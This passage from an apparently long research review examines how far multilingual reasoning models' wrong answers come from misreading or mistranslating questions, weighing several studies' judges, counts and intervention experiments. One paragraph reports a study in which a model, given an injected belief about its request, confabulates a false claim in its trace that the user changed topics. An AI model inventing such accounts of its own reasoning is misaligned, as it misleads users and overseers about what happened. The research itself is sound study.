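| Chinese | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Thai | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Swahili | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Telugu | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Models can answer some questions without a reasoning trace because they have memorized the answers. Liu and colleagues took questions that the models had solved without a trace and changed one number in each, which was meant to make the old answer wrong. Without a trace, the models still gave the old answer at least once in ten attempts for 27% to 32% of the English questions and 37% to 52% of the Swahili ones. These figures are somewhat too high, because about a tenth of the edits left the answer unchanged. The models gave the old answer less often when they could write a new trace.

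Latent reasoning is strongest on easy questions in well-resourced languages. In Swahili, and on hard problems in any language, the models depend more on the written steps, so a mistranslation in those steps is more likely to do harm. The evidence is indirect, since Liu and colleagues forced the models to reason in the language of the question. They also tracked only how early the correct answer emerged, so a wrong answer based on an internal misreading could form just as early without affecting the score.

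### Correcting the faulty sentence

Researchers can test whether a faulty sentence is a cause or a symptom of an error by changing the sentence and seeing whether the result changes. Bao and Carpuat (2026) did this in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, but in a different setting, where the task itself was to translate English sentences into seven languages. In one reasoning trace, Qwen3-8B translated "a chick's down" into Spanish as *plumilla* (pen nib) instead of *plumón* (down feathers), and the same mistake appeared in the finished translation.

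A judge model, GPT-5.2, looked for errors in the traces and separated those that persisted from those the translating model later fixed. Bao and Carpuat left the fixed errors, which are the relevant ones here, out of their analysis. Bilingual annotators then examined a sample of the rest. They confirmed 93% of the reported errors in translations into Urdu, but only half of those in translations into Spanish. Among the errors they confirmed or thought borderline, 84% appeared in the final Spanish translation and 41% in the Urdu, although nearly all the Urdu translations had serious errors of some kind.

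Small corrections to Qwen3-8B's reasoning had little effect on its translations. Bao and Carpuat deleted the faulty sentence from the reasoning trace, or put a warning in front of it, and had the model translate again. Either edit removed fewer than 7% of the errors in every language. A note explaining the problem removed 21% to 32% in Spanish, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Deleting the sentence and everything after it, then having the model reason again from that point, removed about half or more of the errors in these five languages, but overall translation quality fell slightly.

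The results were different for Ministral-3-8B, a model from Mistral. Deleting the sentence or adding the warning removed 41% to 61% of its errors in the same five languages, so how far the written steps control the output apparently depends on the model. The Urdu results are harder to interpret, because giving Qwen3-8B a new trace written with access to the correct translation clearly raised the quality score but, by the researchers' count, fixed only 1 of 399 errors.

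The Qwen3-8B results suggest that a faulty sentence often accompanies an error without being its only cause. They do not apply directly to word problems, because the English sentence was still in the prompt and a model can translate a sentence without any reasoning. Later parts of the trace may also have repeated the mistake after the researchers deleted it once. In the candle problem, by contrast, the misreading certainly produced the wrong answer, but it is unclear whether correcting the sentence would have removed the misreading.

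*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a model would notice and correct its own mistranslation. A user asked a small model for a haiku about a quark, and researchers altered the model's internal representation of the request to introduce the idea of an antibiotic. Even when a warning named the true topic, the model falsely wrote in its trace that the user had first asked for a quark and then corrected this to antibiotics. It then wrote a haiku about antibiotics.

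The antibiotic example involved no translation, and an artificial alteration may be harder to correct than an ordinary misunderstanding. But the result is nearly the opposite of the one with the false rule about multiplying by 9, where the error was in the text and the model used the question to correct it. With the antibiotic, the model misunderstood the request and made up an explanation to fit the misunderstanding. If the same happens with a misread Swahili condition, rereading the question may only produce another argument for the wrong reading.

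## How many wrong answers come from mistranslation, and in which languages and models?

Four studies have sorted the wrong answers of reasoning models by cause. The share that comes from misreading the question ranges from zero, for a large Qwen3 model on competition problems in French, to 84%, for a small Qwen3 model on school problems in ten languages. Most of this spread arises because the researchers tested different languages, models and problems, and their judges looked for different things.

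### The Lost in Translation fraction

Saji and colleagues came closest to counting translation errors in reasoning traces. They collected the wrong answers that QwQ-32B gave when it reasoned in English about questions in other languages. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then checked whether each trace had mistranslated or left out any information from the question. The researchers ran this check four times and averaged the share of traces flagged, which they call the Lost in Translation fraction.

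On MGSM, the fraction of wrong answers that came from mistranslation was 0.77 in low-resource languages and 0.30 in high-resource ones. On GPQA Diamond, which had been translated into Danish and five Indian languages, the fraction varied less, from 0.44 to 0.33.

Their definition of the fraction covers wrong answers that a translation mistake caused and that the model would have avoided by reasoning in the language of the question. But they told the judge, GPT-4o-mini, that the answer was wrong and asked only whether the translation had lost or changed something, which tests neither condition. If a trace harmlessly turned the candle into a matchstick and then made a multiplication error, the correct reply would still be yes.

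The fraction can also be too low, because GPT-4o-mini could miss mistakes. It had to detect them from the Telugu or Swahili text, without a reference translation or the correct answer.

Saji and colleagues examined only wrong answers, so they had no baseline from traces that led to correct ones. If the judge had also found a mistranslation in half of those traces, a fraction of 0.77 among the wrong answers would be much less striking.

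### One false alarm in four

To check GPT-4o-mini's labels, native speakers of Hindi, Malayalam and Bengali labelled 50 MGSM cases in each language, following the same instructions. They agreed with the model in 77% of cases. Cohen's kappa was 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Saji and colleagues also give the judge's precision (the share of its yes answers that the speakers confirmed) and its recall (the share of the speakers' yes answers that it found). Readers can use these figures to estimate the number of cases.

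| Language | Cases | Yes from speakers | Yes from judge | Yes from judge only | Yes from speakers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 50 | 30 | 29 | 5 | 6 |
| Malayalam | 50 | 29 | 29 | 6 | 6 |
| Bengali | 50 | 22 | 25 | 7 | 4 |
| All | 150 | 81 | 83 | 18 | 16 |

The totals are almost the same because the judge's false alarms and misses nearly cancel out. In these three languages, the fraction is therefore a fair estimate of how many traces contain a mistranslation, even though the judge is often wrong about individual traces.

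The judge's errors cancel out only because about half of these traces contained a mistranslation. Of the 69 traces that the speakers considered free of mistranslation, the judge flagged 18, or 26%. If it did the same in French or German, it would report a fraction of 0.26 even if the model had translated every question perfectly, which is only slightly below the 0.30 reported for high-resource languages.

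The reported shares can be roughly corrected for the judge's errors. The judge flags 80% of the wrong answers whose traces contain a mistranslation and 26% of those whose traces don't. If *p* is the true share of wrong answers whose traces contain a mistranslation, the reported share is 0.80*p* + 0.26(1 − *p*). A reported share of 30% then corresponds to a true share of about 7%, and a reported 77% to about 94%.

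These corrected figures depend on few cases, and the judge probably raises fewer false alarms in languages it reads well. Still, the gap between low- and high-resource languages could be larger than in the published figures. The GPQA fractions are harder to correct because the speakers labelled only school mathematics.

### A share of errors and a rate over all questions

Kang and Kim used understanding failures to study doubt in reasoning traces, but the counts of these failures are also useful. Their version of PolyMath's easiest level has 125 problems in each of ten languages, or 1,250 questions per model.

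| Model | Wrong answers | Understanding failures | Share of wrong answers | Rate over all questions | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 433 | 358 | 82.7% | 28.6% | 75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 346 | 292 | 84.4% | 23.4% | 54 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 157 | 92 | 58.6% | 7.4% | 65 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 142 | 59 | 41.5% | 4.7% | 83 |

Developers deciding what to improve need to know the share of wrong answers that come from understanding failures, while users deciding whether to trust a model need to know how often these failures occur across all questions. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Qwen3-8B misunderstood fewer questions than Qwen3-4B, but understanding failures made up a larger share of its errors because its other errors fell by a larger proportion. For gpt-oss-120b, understanding failures made up 41.5% of errors, but the model misunderstood fewer than 5 in 100 questions.

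The number of other errors varies little between models, from 54 to 83, and is highest for the strongest model. gpt-oss-120b gave 291 fewer wrong answers than Qwen3-4B and had 299 fewer understanding failures, so its entire advantage came from understanding more of the questions. School problems are easy enough that even the smallest of the four models can usually solve the ones it understands.

These counts are a better measure of what caused wrong answers than the Lost in Translation fraction, because they include only misunderstandings that affected the solution. The judge, GPT-5.5, is also much stronger than GPT-4o-mini. But it did not see the reasoning traces, and it could not tell from a final response like the one in the kitten problem whether the model mistranslated a phrase or mixed up the numbers later. The counts therefore mix translation errors in the traces with other misunderstandings,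 in unknown proportions.

The accuracy scores support the count for Qwen3-4B. The model solved 95.7% of the problems in English and an average of 64.4% across all ten languages, including English, a difference of 31.3 percentage points. If misunderstanding the other languages causes this loss, about 31% of all questions should show an understanding failure, and GPT-5.5 found one in 28.6% of them.

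### A few languages account for most of the failures

Error rates vary so widely across the ten languages that the average is a poor guide to any one of them. Qwen3-4B got 4% of the problems wrong in English and between 10% and 17% in Korean, Arabic, Chinese, Thai and Bengali. It got 33% wrong in Telugu, 67% in Swahili and over 90% in both Yoruba and Zulu.

Yoruba and Zulu account for about half of the model's wrong answers, and adding Swahili and Telugu brings the share to four-fifths. The same model would have had a very different rate on a test with a different set of languages.

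Yoruba and Zulu are also the two languages missing from the original PolyMath. Kang and Kim had GPT-4.1 translate the English problems into them, so some of the failures may come from faulty questions. Leaving both languages out gives a more cautious estimate. Even if all of the roughly 229 wrong answers in Yoruba and Zulu were understanding failures, about 129 of the 358 must have occurred in the other eight languages, where the model gave about 204 wrong answers. Misunderstanding would then account for at least 63% of the errors in those eight languages, or wrong answers to about 13% of the questions. The estimate is approximate because the accuracy scores are averages over three runs and the error counts are not.

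### Misreadings in competition mathematics

*Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a large model trained on R1's output, on much harder problems. The 60 problems came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and were posed in nine languages other than English. The model reasoned in English in one set of runs and in the language of the question in another, with five attempts at each problem.

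Gemini-2.5-Pro identified the single most damaging mistake in each of 100 wrong answers for each language and each way of reasoning. A comprehension error means that the tested model misinterpreted the goal, the constraints, the variables or a key term, for example by calculating an area instead of a perimeter.

| Most damaging mistake | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in the question's language |
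|---|---|---|
| Faulty step in the reasoning | 47.6% | 34.4% |
| Missing or misused concept | 21.4% | 24.9% |
| Faulty output, such as endless repetition | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| Comprehension or calculation | 30.3% | 29.4% |

The last row combines two categories and is the remainder after subtracting the others. Comprehension errors thus made up less than a third of the total, far below the 83% for Qwen3-4B on school problems, except in Latvian, where they made up about 34% whichever language the model reasoned in. In Telugu, switching from English to Telugu reasoning mainly increased conceptual errors, from 14% of the total to 28%.

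The Latvian result casts doubt on the idea that these errors arise in translation. If the model lost the meaning while putting the question into English, it should have misread fewer questions when it reasoned in Latvian. Instead, comprehension errors made up the same share of failures and affected more of the attempts overall. With English reasoning, 52% of the model's attempts at the Latvian problems failed, so comprehension errors affected about 18% of all attempts. With Latvian reasoning, 79% failed, including 6% that Barua and colleagues marked wrong for not being in Latvian, so comprehension errors affected about a quarter of all attempts. The model had trouble with the Latvian text itself, or with competition problems in any language.

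The scores on the English originals suggest that both contributed. The model, reasoning in English each time, solved 56.3% of the English problems and 47.7% of the Latvian ones. The change of language therefore lowered the score by about 9 points, half of the 18% that Gemini-2.5-Pro attributed to comprehension. Many of the other misread attempts would probably have failed in English too. Counting comprehension errors on the English originals would show how many, but Barua and colleagues sorted errors only for the other nine languages.

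The check on the judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, was also fairly light. Native speakers of Chinese, Telugu, French and Japanese reviewed 20 cases each and mostly agreed with it, but no Latvian speaker took part.

### Why the errors of stronger models look logical

Skorobogat and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion from Saji and colleagues. They sorted by hand every error that Qwen3-235B-Thinking made on MT-AIME24 in 11 languages. Most of the errors, including all of those in French, Russian and Thai, were mistakes in logic or arithmetic. In four other models, semantic errors, in which the model misunderstood the translated question, rarely exceeded 25% in any language. They take this as further evidence that translated mathematics tests, including MGSM and PolyMath, mainly measure reasoning ability.

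The results mostly fit together once the difficulty of the problems comes into it. Let *u* be the chance that a model misunderstands a question, and *s* the chance that it solves a question it has understood. If every misunderstanding leads to a wrong answer, the share of wrong answers due to misunderstanding is

*u* / (*u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *s*)).

| Chance of misunderstanding a question | Share of errors if the model solves 95% of what it understands | Share of errors if it solves 50% |
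|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 46% |
| 10% | 69% | 18% |
| 5% | 51% | 10% |

Misunderstanding will thus cause a larger share of a model's errors on an easy test than on a hard one, even if the model misunderstands one question in ten on both. On the school problems, gpt-oss-120b misunderstood 4.7% of the questions and solved 93% of the rest, so misunderstanding caused the observed 41.5% of its errors. If the problems had been so hard that it solved only half of those it understood, the same 4.7% would have made up 9% of its errors.

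Competition problems also contain less ordinary language to misunderstand. The method of counting affects the results too. If a trace contains both a mistranslated word and a faulty proof, GPT-4o-mini should answer yes when asked about mistranslation, but someone who has to choose one cause may well choose the proof.

The figures of 100% also depend on very few cases. MT-AIME24 has 30 problems in each language, and a strong model gets only some of them wrong. If a model makes five errors in French and none is a misunderstanding, the true share could be as high as 45% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

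The remaining disagreement is about how far to generalise. Skorobogat and colleagues have good evidence about strong models on competition mathematics, but their conclusion does not carry over to easy problems in low-resource languages, since two-fifths of even gpt-oss-120b's errors on PolyMath's easiest level came from misunderstanding. The high fractions for QwQ-32B on MGSM also do not apply to a stronger model working on harder problems.

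### Strong in mathematics, weak in the language

A model can do well on translated mathematics and still handle the languages badly. Skorobogat and colleagues show this with their main test, Lost in Translation, which is unrelated to the fraction of the same name. A model translates an English text through a chain of four languages and back into English. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, then compares the result with the original and deducts points for errors. The table gives the percentage of texts that scored at least 80 points, a common threshold for a usable translation.

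| Model | High-resource chains | Medium-resource chains | Low-resource chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, without reasoning | 97.0 | 94.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B, without reasoning | 89.0 | 81.3 | 32.0 |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8 | 80.0 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 80.0 | 61.0 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.0 | 43.0 | 1.3 |

Qwen3-235B's mistakes in competition mathematics were overwhelmingly errors of logic. But when it translated text through the two low-resource chains, almost none of the text was still usable. One chain runs through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and the other through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani.

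The test is much harder than reading a question because the model has to write in every language as well as understand it, and mistakes accumulate over five translations. One language that the model barely knows is enough to ruin a chain. The low scores therefore do not mean that gpt-oss-120b misreads nearly every question in Swahili. Its 4.7% rate of understanding failures on school problems also suggests that it does not, although that rate is for a different set of languages.

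Google's closed model Gemini-3-Flash is the best guide here to what the leading models of 2026 can do, since the error counts for school problems all come from open-weight models released in 2025. It got 78.5% of texts through the African chain and 40% through the South American one. For a model this strong, serious misunderstandings are probably uncommon in Swahili but may still be frequent in Quechua or Guarani.

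Barua and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to separate skill in mathematics from knowledge of a language. They trained four base models (models that have learned from large amounts of text but not yet from examples of reasoning) on the same 20,000 English reasoning traces. They tested the models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems that they had machine-translated. The models always reasoned in English, so apart from any faults in the translated test, a lower score in another language should mainly reflect trouble understanding the question.

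| Base model | English | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.2% | 74.2% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 92.2% | 80.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.6% | 90.2% | 71.4% |
| Gemma3-12B | 76.6% | 72.8% | 67.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is Qwen2.5-7B trained further on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical text in English and Chinese. The extra training helped a little in English and more in Telugu, but the score in Swahili fell by 5 points. Gemma3-12B was the weakest of the four models at mathematics in English, yet it lost only about 10 points in Swahili, compared with 40 for Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma's training text covered more than 140 languages, while Qwen2.5's covered only 29. The two models also differ in size and design, so the number of languages may not be the whole explanation.

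Size alone does not guarantee an improvement either. Barua and colleagues gave the AIME problems to four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained on the same R1 output. When reasoning in English, all four did about as well on problems in Chinese and French as on problems in English. In Marathi, Telugu and Swahili, even the largest scored well below its English result. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model almost closed the gap in Swahili (55.3%, against 56.3% in English) but not in Telugu (45.3%). Swahili is usually the hardest of these languages for the Qwen models, so a ranking of languages by difficulty holds only for a particular family of models.

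### Outside mathematics

The GPQA Diamond fractions of 0.33 to 0.44 are the most direct estimate for another subject, science, but the same doubts about the judge apply. The evidence for general knowledge is less direct. Zhao and colleagues, who planted false numbers in reasoning traces, also tested eight models in the same study on MMMLU, a translated version of the MMLU knowledge test.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B answered 84% of the questions correctly in English, 78% in German, 63% in Swahili and 40% in Yoruba. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%. The model was told to think in the language of the question, but it wrote fewer than 10% of the sentences in its German, Swahili and Yoruba traces in that language, so it probably reasoned mostly in English.

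The questions are the same in every language, and the model answers most of them correctly in English, so it has the knowledge they require. The 44-point loss in Yoruba probably comes from misunderstanding the questions, faults in their translation, or both. Zhao and colleagues did not sort these errors by cause, so their results don't show how many came from mistranslation.

The results are very different on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge. Skorobogat and colleagues found that more than 96% of Qwen3-235B-Thinking's errors in Bengali and Chinese were gaps in knowledge. In four other models, semantic errors rarely exceeded 10%. INCLUDE's questions come from the regions themselves, rather than from one set translated into every language, and a model may not know the answer in any language. In the formula, *s* is low, so misunderstandings make up a small share of the errors even if they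 are fairly common.

Some mistranslations may also look like gaps in a model's knowledge. If a model confuses the name of a local institution with another word, as the Telugu fact-checking system did with BRO and "brother", it will look for facts about the wrong thing. Someone who reads only the resulting false statement could easily conclude that the model lacked the relevant facts. This is more likely with regional names and customs than with word problems, where readers can often trace a wrong number to a phrase in the question.

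Medicine and law are among MMLU's subjects, but the MMMLU scores combine them with the other subjects. None of the four studies that sorted errors by cause gives a separate figure for either field. Both fields rely heavily on units, exceptions and technical terms, which models mistranslated in the mathematics and physics examples.

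## What happens when the model is given the correct English meaning?

An experiment can test the cause of wrong answers more directly than a judge who infers it from the text, by giving the model the correct meaning of the question and counting how many more problems it solves. Kang and colleagues did this in the same study that divides the process into understanding, reasoning and responding. It was released in October 2025 and published in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

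### An English version at the start of the trace

The question stays in its original language, but the researchers write the first lines of the model's reasoning trace. Writing as the model, they give the reference translation as its understanding of the question and say it will solve the problem on that basis. The model then continues the trace. Kang and colleagues used the test's own English version as the reference translation to avoid introducing new translation errors.

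The main models were Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b, and the experiment was repeated with Qwen3-1.7B, 8B and 14B. The ten languages were English, German, Spanish, Arabic, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. In each language, the models answered 125 problems at each of PolyMath's low, medium and high difficulty levels, plus 257 science, mathematics and engineering questions from MMLU-ProX-Lite. All scores are averages over three runs.

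The English version helped most in Swahili. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at PolyMath's low level, where every model did best in English.

| Model | English | Swahili | Swahili with the English version | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 | 7.2 | 67.7 | 73% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.5 | 29.3 | 88.0 | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 | 61.3 | 93.3 | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.2 | 73.3 | 92.0 | 85% |
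| gpt-oss-20b | 96.0 | 78.7 | 88.8 | 58% |

The English version cut Qwen3-4B's wrong answers from 70.7% to 12.0%, a reduction of 83%. GPT-5.5 also attributed 83% of the same model's errors to misunderstanding. The exact match is partly luck, because GPT-5.5 judged errors in a different set of languages, but two very different methods gave similar figures.

### Dividing up the gap

Kang and colleagues then estimated how much each of the three stages contributes to the multilingual gap, which they call *H*. To measure the last stage, they read the answer from the reasoning trace instead of the final response. This recovers the answer if a model works out the right number but garbles it when writing in Swahili.

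The two changes give four scores. *S0* is the ordinary score, *SU* the score with the English version, *ST* the score with answers from the trace, and *SUT* the score with both. These are Qwen3-4B's scores in Swahili at the low level:

| | Answer from the final response | Answer from the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili question only | *S0* = 29.3 | *ST* = 31.7 |
| With the English version | *SU* = 88.0 | *SUT* = 90.1 |

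The English version may help more or less depending on where the answer is read from. Kang and colleagues therefore calculate its gain both ways and take the average, and they do the same for reading the answer from the trace. This is a Shapley decomposition, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the factors that produced it without favouring whichever comes first. The contributions of understanding (*U*), generation (*G*, writing the response) and reasoning (*R*) are:

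*U* = ½[(*SU* − *S0*) + (*SUT* − *ST*)]

*G* = ½[(*ST* − *S0*) + (*SUT* − *SU*)]

*R* = *H* − *U* − *G*

If *U* or *G* is negative, Kang and colleagues set it to zero. Dividing each contribution by *H* gives its share of the gap.

In the Swahili example, *H* is 96.5 − 29.3 = 67.2 points. The English version adds 58.7 points to the score from final responses and 58.4 to the score from traces, so *U* is about 58.6. Reading the answer from the trace adds 2.4 points without the English version and 2.1 with it, so *G* is about 2.3. The remaining 6.4 points are attributed to reasoning. Understanding accounts for about 87% of the gap, generation for 3% and reasoning for 10%.

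The averaging makes little difference here, except for Qwen3-1.7B. In Swahili, reading that model's answers from the trace adds only 1.1 points when it has no help understanding the question, but 11.8 points when it has the English version. This model, the smallest, often has trouble reporting its answer in Swahili, but that hardly affects its score unless the answer it reached is correct.

The experiment does not measure reasoning directly. When neither *U* nor *G* is negative, their sum is *SUT* − *S0*, so *R* is the best language's score minus *SUT*. Anything that still lowers the score after both changes, even a scoring error, counts as a reasoning failure.

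### Easy and hard problems

To get one figure for all languages, Kang and colleagues weight each language by the size of its gap and leave out languages whose scores are not significantly below the best. They find that understanding generally accounts for the largest share, with no consistent trend across difficulty levels. When all nine languages below the best are included, understanding's share for Qwen3-4B, calculated from accuracy scores, is about 71% at the low level and 66% at both the medium and high levels.

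These are shares of the gap between languages, and they can differ greatly from the share of wrong answers removed. At the high level, which consists mostly of competition problems, the English version raised Qwen3-4B's Swahili score from 28.8% to 50.4%. That closed 86% of the gap to English but removed only 30% of the wrong answers, because the model fails nearly half of these problems in English too. Misunderstanding can therefore explain most of the gap between Swahili and English but cause only a minority of the errors, as it did in the competition mathematics that Barua and colleagues studied.

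Another way to measure the effect is to divide each language's score by the score in the best language and average the results. A value of 1 would mean no gap between languages.

| PolyMath level | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B with the English version | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-20b with the English version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Medium | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| High | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

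Kang and colleagues conclude from these ratios that the gap collapses once the model understands the question. That fairly describes five of the six comparisons, but at the low level, gpt-oss-20b keeps about two-thirds of its gap. Across all nine languages, the share calculated for understanding there is only about 28%, compared with 69% for reasoning. In German, the model scored 85.6% without the English version and 84.5% with it, compared with 96.0% on the English questions.

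### A smaller role in German than in Swahili

Understanding also explains less of the gap in high-resource languages. The shares below come from applying the formulas to Qwen3-4B's scores at the low level.

| Language | Gap to English (points) | Due to understanding (points) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 8.5 | 1.9 | 22% |
| Spanish | 2.6 | 1.0 | 37% |
| Arabic | 6.9 | 3.0 | 43% |
| Korean | 5.8 | 2.8 | 48% |
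| Japanese | 11.2 | 6.2 | 55% |
| Thai | 11.4 | 7.1 | 62% |
| Telugu | 26.6 | 18.1 | 68% |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 11.4 | 85% |
| Swahili | 67.2 | 58.6 | 87% |

The shares at the top of the table are unreliable because the entire Spanish gap is only about three problems out of 125. Swahili alone makes up 44% of the combined gap, and without it the overall share due to understanding falls from 71% to 59%.

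Given the English version, Qwen3-4B solves 89.6% of the German problems and 95.2% of the English ones. It is odd to call this remaining gap a reasoning failure, because the model has the same English text in both cases and reasons mostly in English. The German wording still in the prompt might distract it, or the scoring might reject some correct German answers, and neither has much to do with the quality of the reasoning.

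### Translation quality and accuracy

If misunderstanding causes most of the gap, models should do best in the languages they translate well. Kang and colleagues had the five models translate sentences into English from FLORES-200, a collection of texts in some 200 languages. GPT-4.1 then scored each translation from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect) using a method called GEMBA-DA. Across the ten languages and five models, the scores correlated at 0.951 with relative accuracy (accuracy as a fraction of the model's accuracy in its best language) at PolyMath's low level.

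That is a very strong correlation, but a few extreme cases contribute a lot to it. Of the 45 relative accuracies for languages other than English, only six are below 0.75, all from the three smaller Qwen3 models in Swahili, Telugu or Bengali. The lowest is Qwen3-1.7B's 0.08 in Swahili. The correlation might be much weaker among the languages that a model handles reasonably well.

It also cannot show that poor translation causes the wrong answers. A model that has seen little Swahili text will probably be bad at translating Swahili, following Swahili instructions and writing Swahili, and all three weaknesses will correlate with low accuracy. The experiment with the English version is better evidence because the researchers changed what the model knew about the question without changing the model.

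### What else the English version changes

The inserted lines correct a mistake, but they also restate the whole problem in a form that might help the model even if it had interpreted the original correctly.

For English questions, the inserted text only repeats what the model has already read. Across the five models and four sets of questions, this changed the scores by between −2.7 and +3.0 points, with an average of +0.2, so repetition is evidently not what helps. The language of the inserted text also matters. When Kang and colleagues inserted Spanish, Arabic, Thai or Telugu translations for questions that Qwen3-4B had probably misunderstood, English worked best overall, and accuracy dropped as they moved to languages with fewer resources.

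The exact wording of the inserted lines seems unimportant. Kang and colleagues tried three other versions of the lines with Qwen3-4B, and understanding accounted for the largest share of the gap each time. It also accounted for a substantial part of the gap in two other models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and SmolLM3-3B.

A harder problem is that the experiment replaces the model's entire reading of the question, so it cannot show whether a single mistranslated phrase caused a wrong answer or was only a symptom. The gain from a full English version reflects failures of any kind to understand the question, and an unknown share of it comes from translation errors in the reasoning trace. Some of the gain may also come from questions that were badly translated in the test itself, since the English version corrects those too.

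### Where the arithmetic is fragile

Replacing negative contributions with zero can shift points from one stage to another. The clearest case is gpt-oss-20b in Swahili at the medium level, where the gap is 9.6 points. Reading answers from the trace lowered the score from 58.9% to 52.3%, although it should do little harm. In a sample of such cases for this model, Kang and colleagues found correct answers that the automatic checker had rejected because of their phrasing.

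This fault in the checking makes understanding look more important. The English version raises the score from final responses by 5.1 points, or 53% of the gap. It raises the score from traces by 13.8 points, mostly because that score was too low before. The average gain is about 9.5 points, or 98% of the gap. The estimate for generation is about −2.3 points, which is set to zero, so almost none of the gap is left for reasoning.

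The contributions can also add up to more than the gap. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, Qwen3-4B's Thai score is 3.9 points below its best score, but the formulas assign 4.3 points to understanding. Reasoning would have to contribute −0.4 points for the total to match the gap, but Kang and colleagues define its contribution as never negative. The excess of 0.4 points is about one question and could easily be chance. These problems don't change the conclusion for Swahili and Telugu, where the Qwen3 gaps are large, but they make the shares rough at best for languages with small gaps.

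Chance matters even more for single questions, because a model may fail a problem once and solve it the next time with no help. Kang and Kim reused the method in 2026 and had the model attempt each question four times without the reference translation and four times with it at the start of the trace. They count translation as useful if it produces at least two more correct answers out of four. This removes much of the noise, but a question that the model solves half the time either way would still meet that threshold about one time in seven.

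### Changing the language of the trace

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Input Understanding*, argue that misunderstanding is an incomplete explanation. They varied the language of the question and the language of the trace separately, opening the trace with a sentence in the language they wanted the model to use. Qwen3-4B solved these percentages of PolyMath problems:

| Question | Trace | Low level | Medium level |
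|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 92.8 | 53.6 |
| Swahili | English | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| English | Swahili | 52.8 | 0.0 |
| Swahili | Swahili | 24.0 | 2.4 |

The first two rows show the model's usual behaviour and agree well with the earlier study. Asking in Swahili instead of English lowered the score by 68.8 points at the low level and 28.0 at the medium level. In Kang and colleagues' data, the same model's score fell by 67.2 and 29.1 points.

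The third row contains the new finding. The question was in English, so the model had no Swahili to misread, but making it reason in Swahili lowered its score by 40 points on low-difficulty problems and to zero on medium-difficulty ones. Under Shapley averaging of these four scores, the language of the question accounts for 71% of the total loss between an all-English and an all-Swahili problem at low difficulty, but only 25% at medium difficulty. The language of the trace accounts for the rest.

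To find out what goes wrong in such traces, Zhang and colleagues broke down correct English solutions into the intermediate results they depend on, then had GPT-5.4 look for the same results in the traces. At the medium level, Qwen3-4B correctly established 78% of them on average when it reasoned in English and 12% when it reasoned in Swahili. In one example, the model correctly places a quarter of 1,000 items, or 250, but then takes a third of those 250 instead of a third of the remaining 750.

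That mistake closely resembles the one in the kitten problem, where the model multiplied the wrong group of animals by three. But this question was in English, so misreading Swahili did not cause the error. A wrong referent in a trace is therefore weak evidence of a mistranslation unless someone can also identify the phrase the model misread.

Both studies find that a question in Swahili causes a large loss when the reasoning trace is in English, as it usually is. Zhang and colleagues found an additional loss in models that reason in the user's language. The two studies therefore disagree less than the title *Beyond Input Understanding* suggests.

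### Models trained to reason in the user's language

All of these experiments used models that had already been trained. *Isolating the Language Shell* (2026) points out that the research in general does this, and so leaves open how the language of the training examples shapes what a model learns.

Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*. They trained separate versions of Qwen3-8B-Base to reason in French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili, each on about 10 billion tokens of translated examples. They then gave each version the same mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming questions in both its own language and English. Each version reasoned in its own language in both cases.

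Every version did better when the questions were in English, even though this training had included no English examples. The difference was 5.5 points for Swahili, 3.7 for Chinese and between 1.3 and 1.4 for the three European languages. The order matches the earlier results, but the losses are far smaller than the 67 points that Qwen3-4B lost on school problems. The tests and models differ, so training may not explain the whole reduction. But it clearly helped, because a version trained only in English averaged 38% on the Swahili questions, compared with 67% for the Swahili version.

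The Swahili version scores higher on English questions than on Swahili ones, even though it reasons in Swahili and so has to translate only the English ones. Faults in the translated tests could explain part of this difference. Otherwise, the errors described as "lost in translation" seem to come from difficulty reading Swahili, whether or not the model then has to translate it.

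## Is the fault in the model's reasoning or in the translated test question?

Some wrong answers come from mistakes in the translated test question, and in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter and colleagues at Google looked for such mistakes in MGSM. In one problem, a glass costs $5, but every second glass costs only 60% of the price. The German version has *jedes weitere Glas*, so every glass after the first is cheaper. Four glasses therefore cost $16 in English (5 + 3 + 5 + 3) and $14 in German (5 + 3 + 3 + 3). In another problem, an orange costs "5 less" than a watermelon in English and "5 times less" in German. If the watermelon costs $10, the orange costs $5 in English and $2 in German. A third problem asks how many girls are not in the Girl Scouts, while the German version asks how many are.

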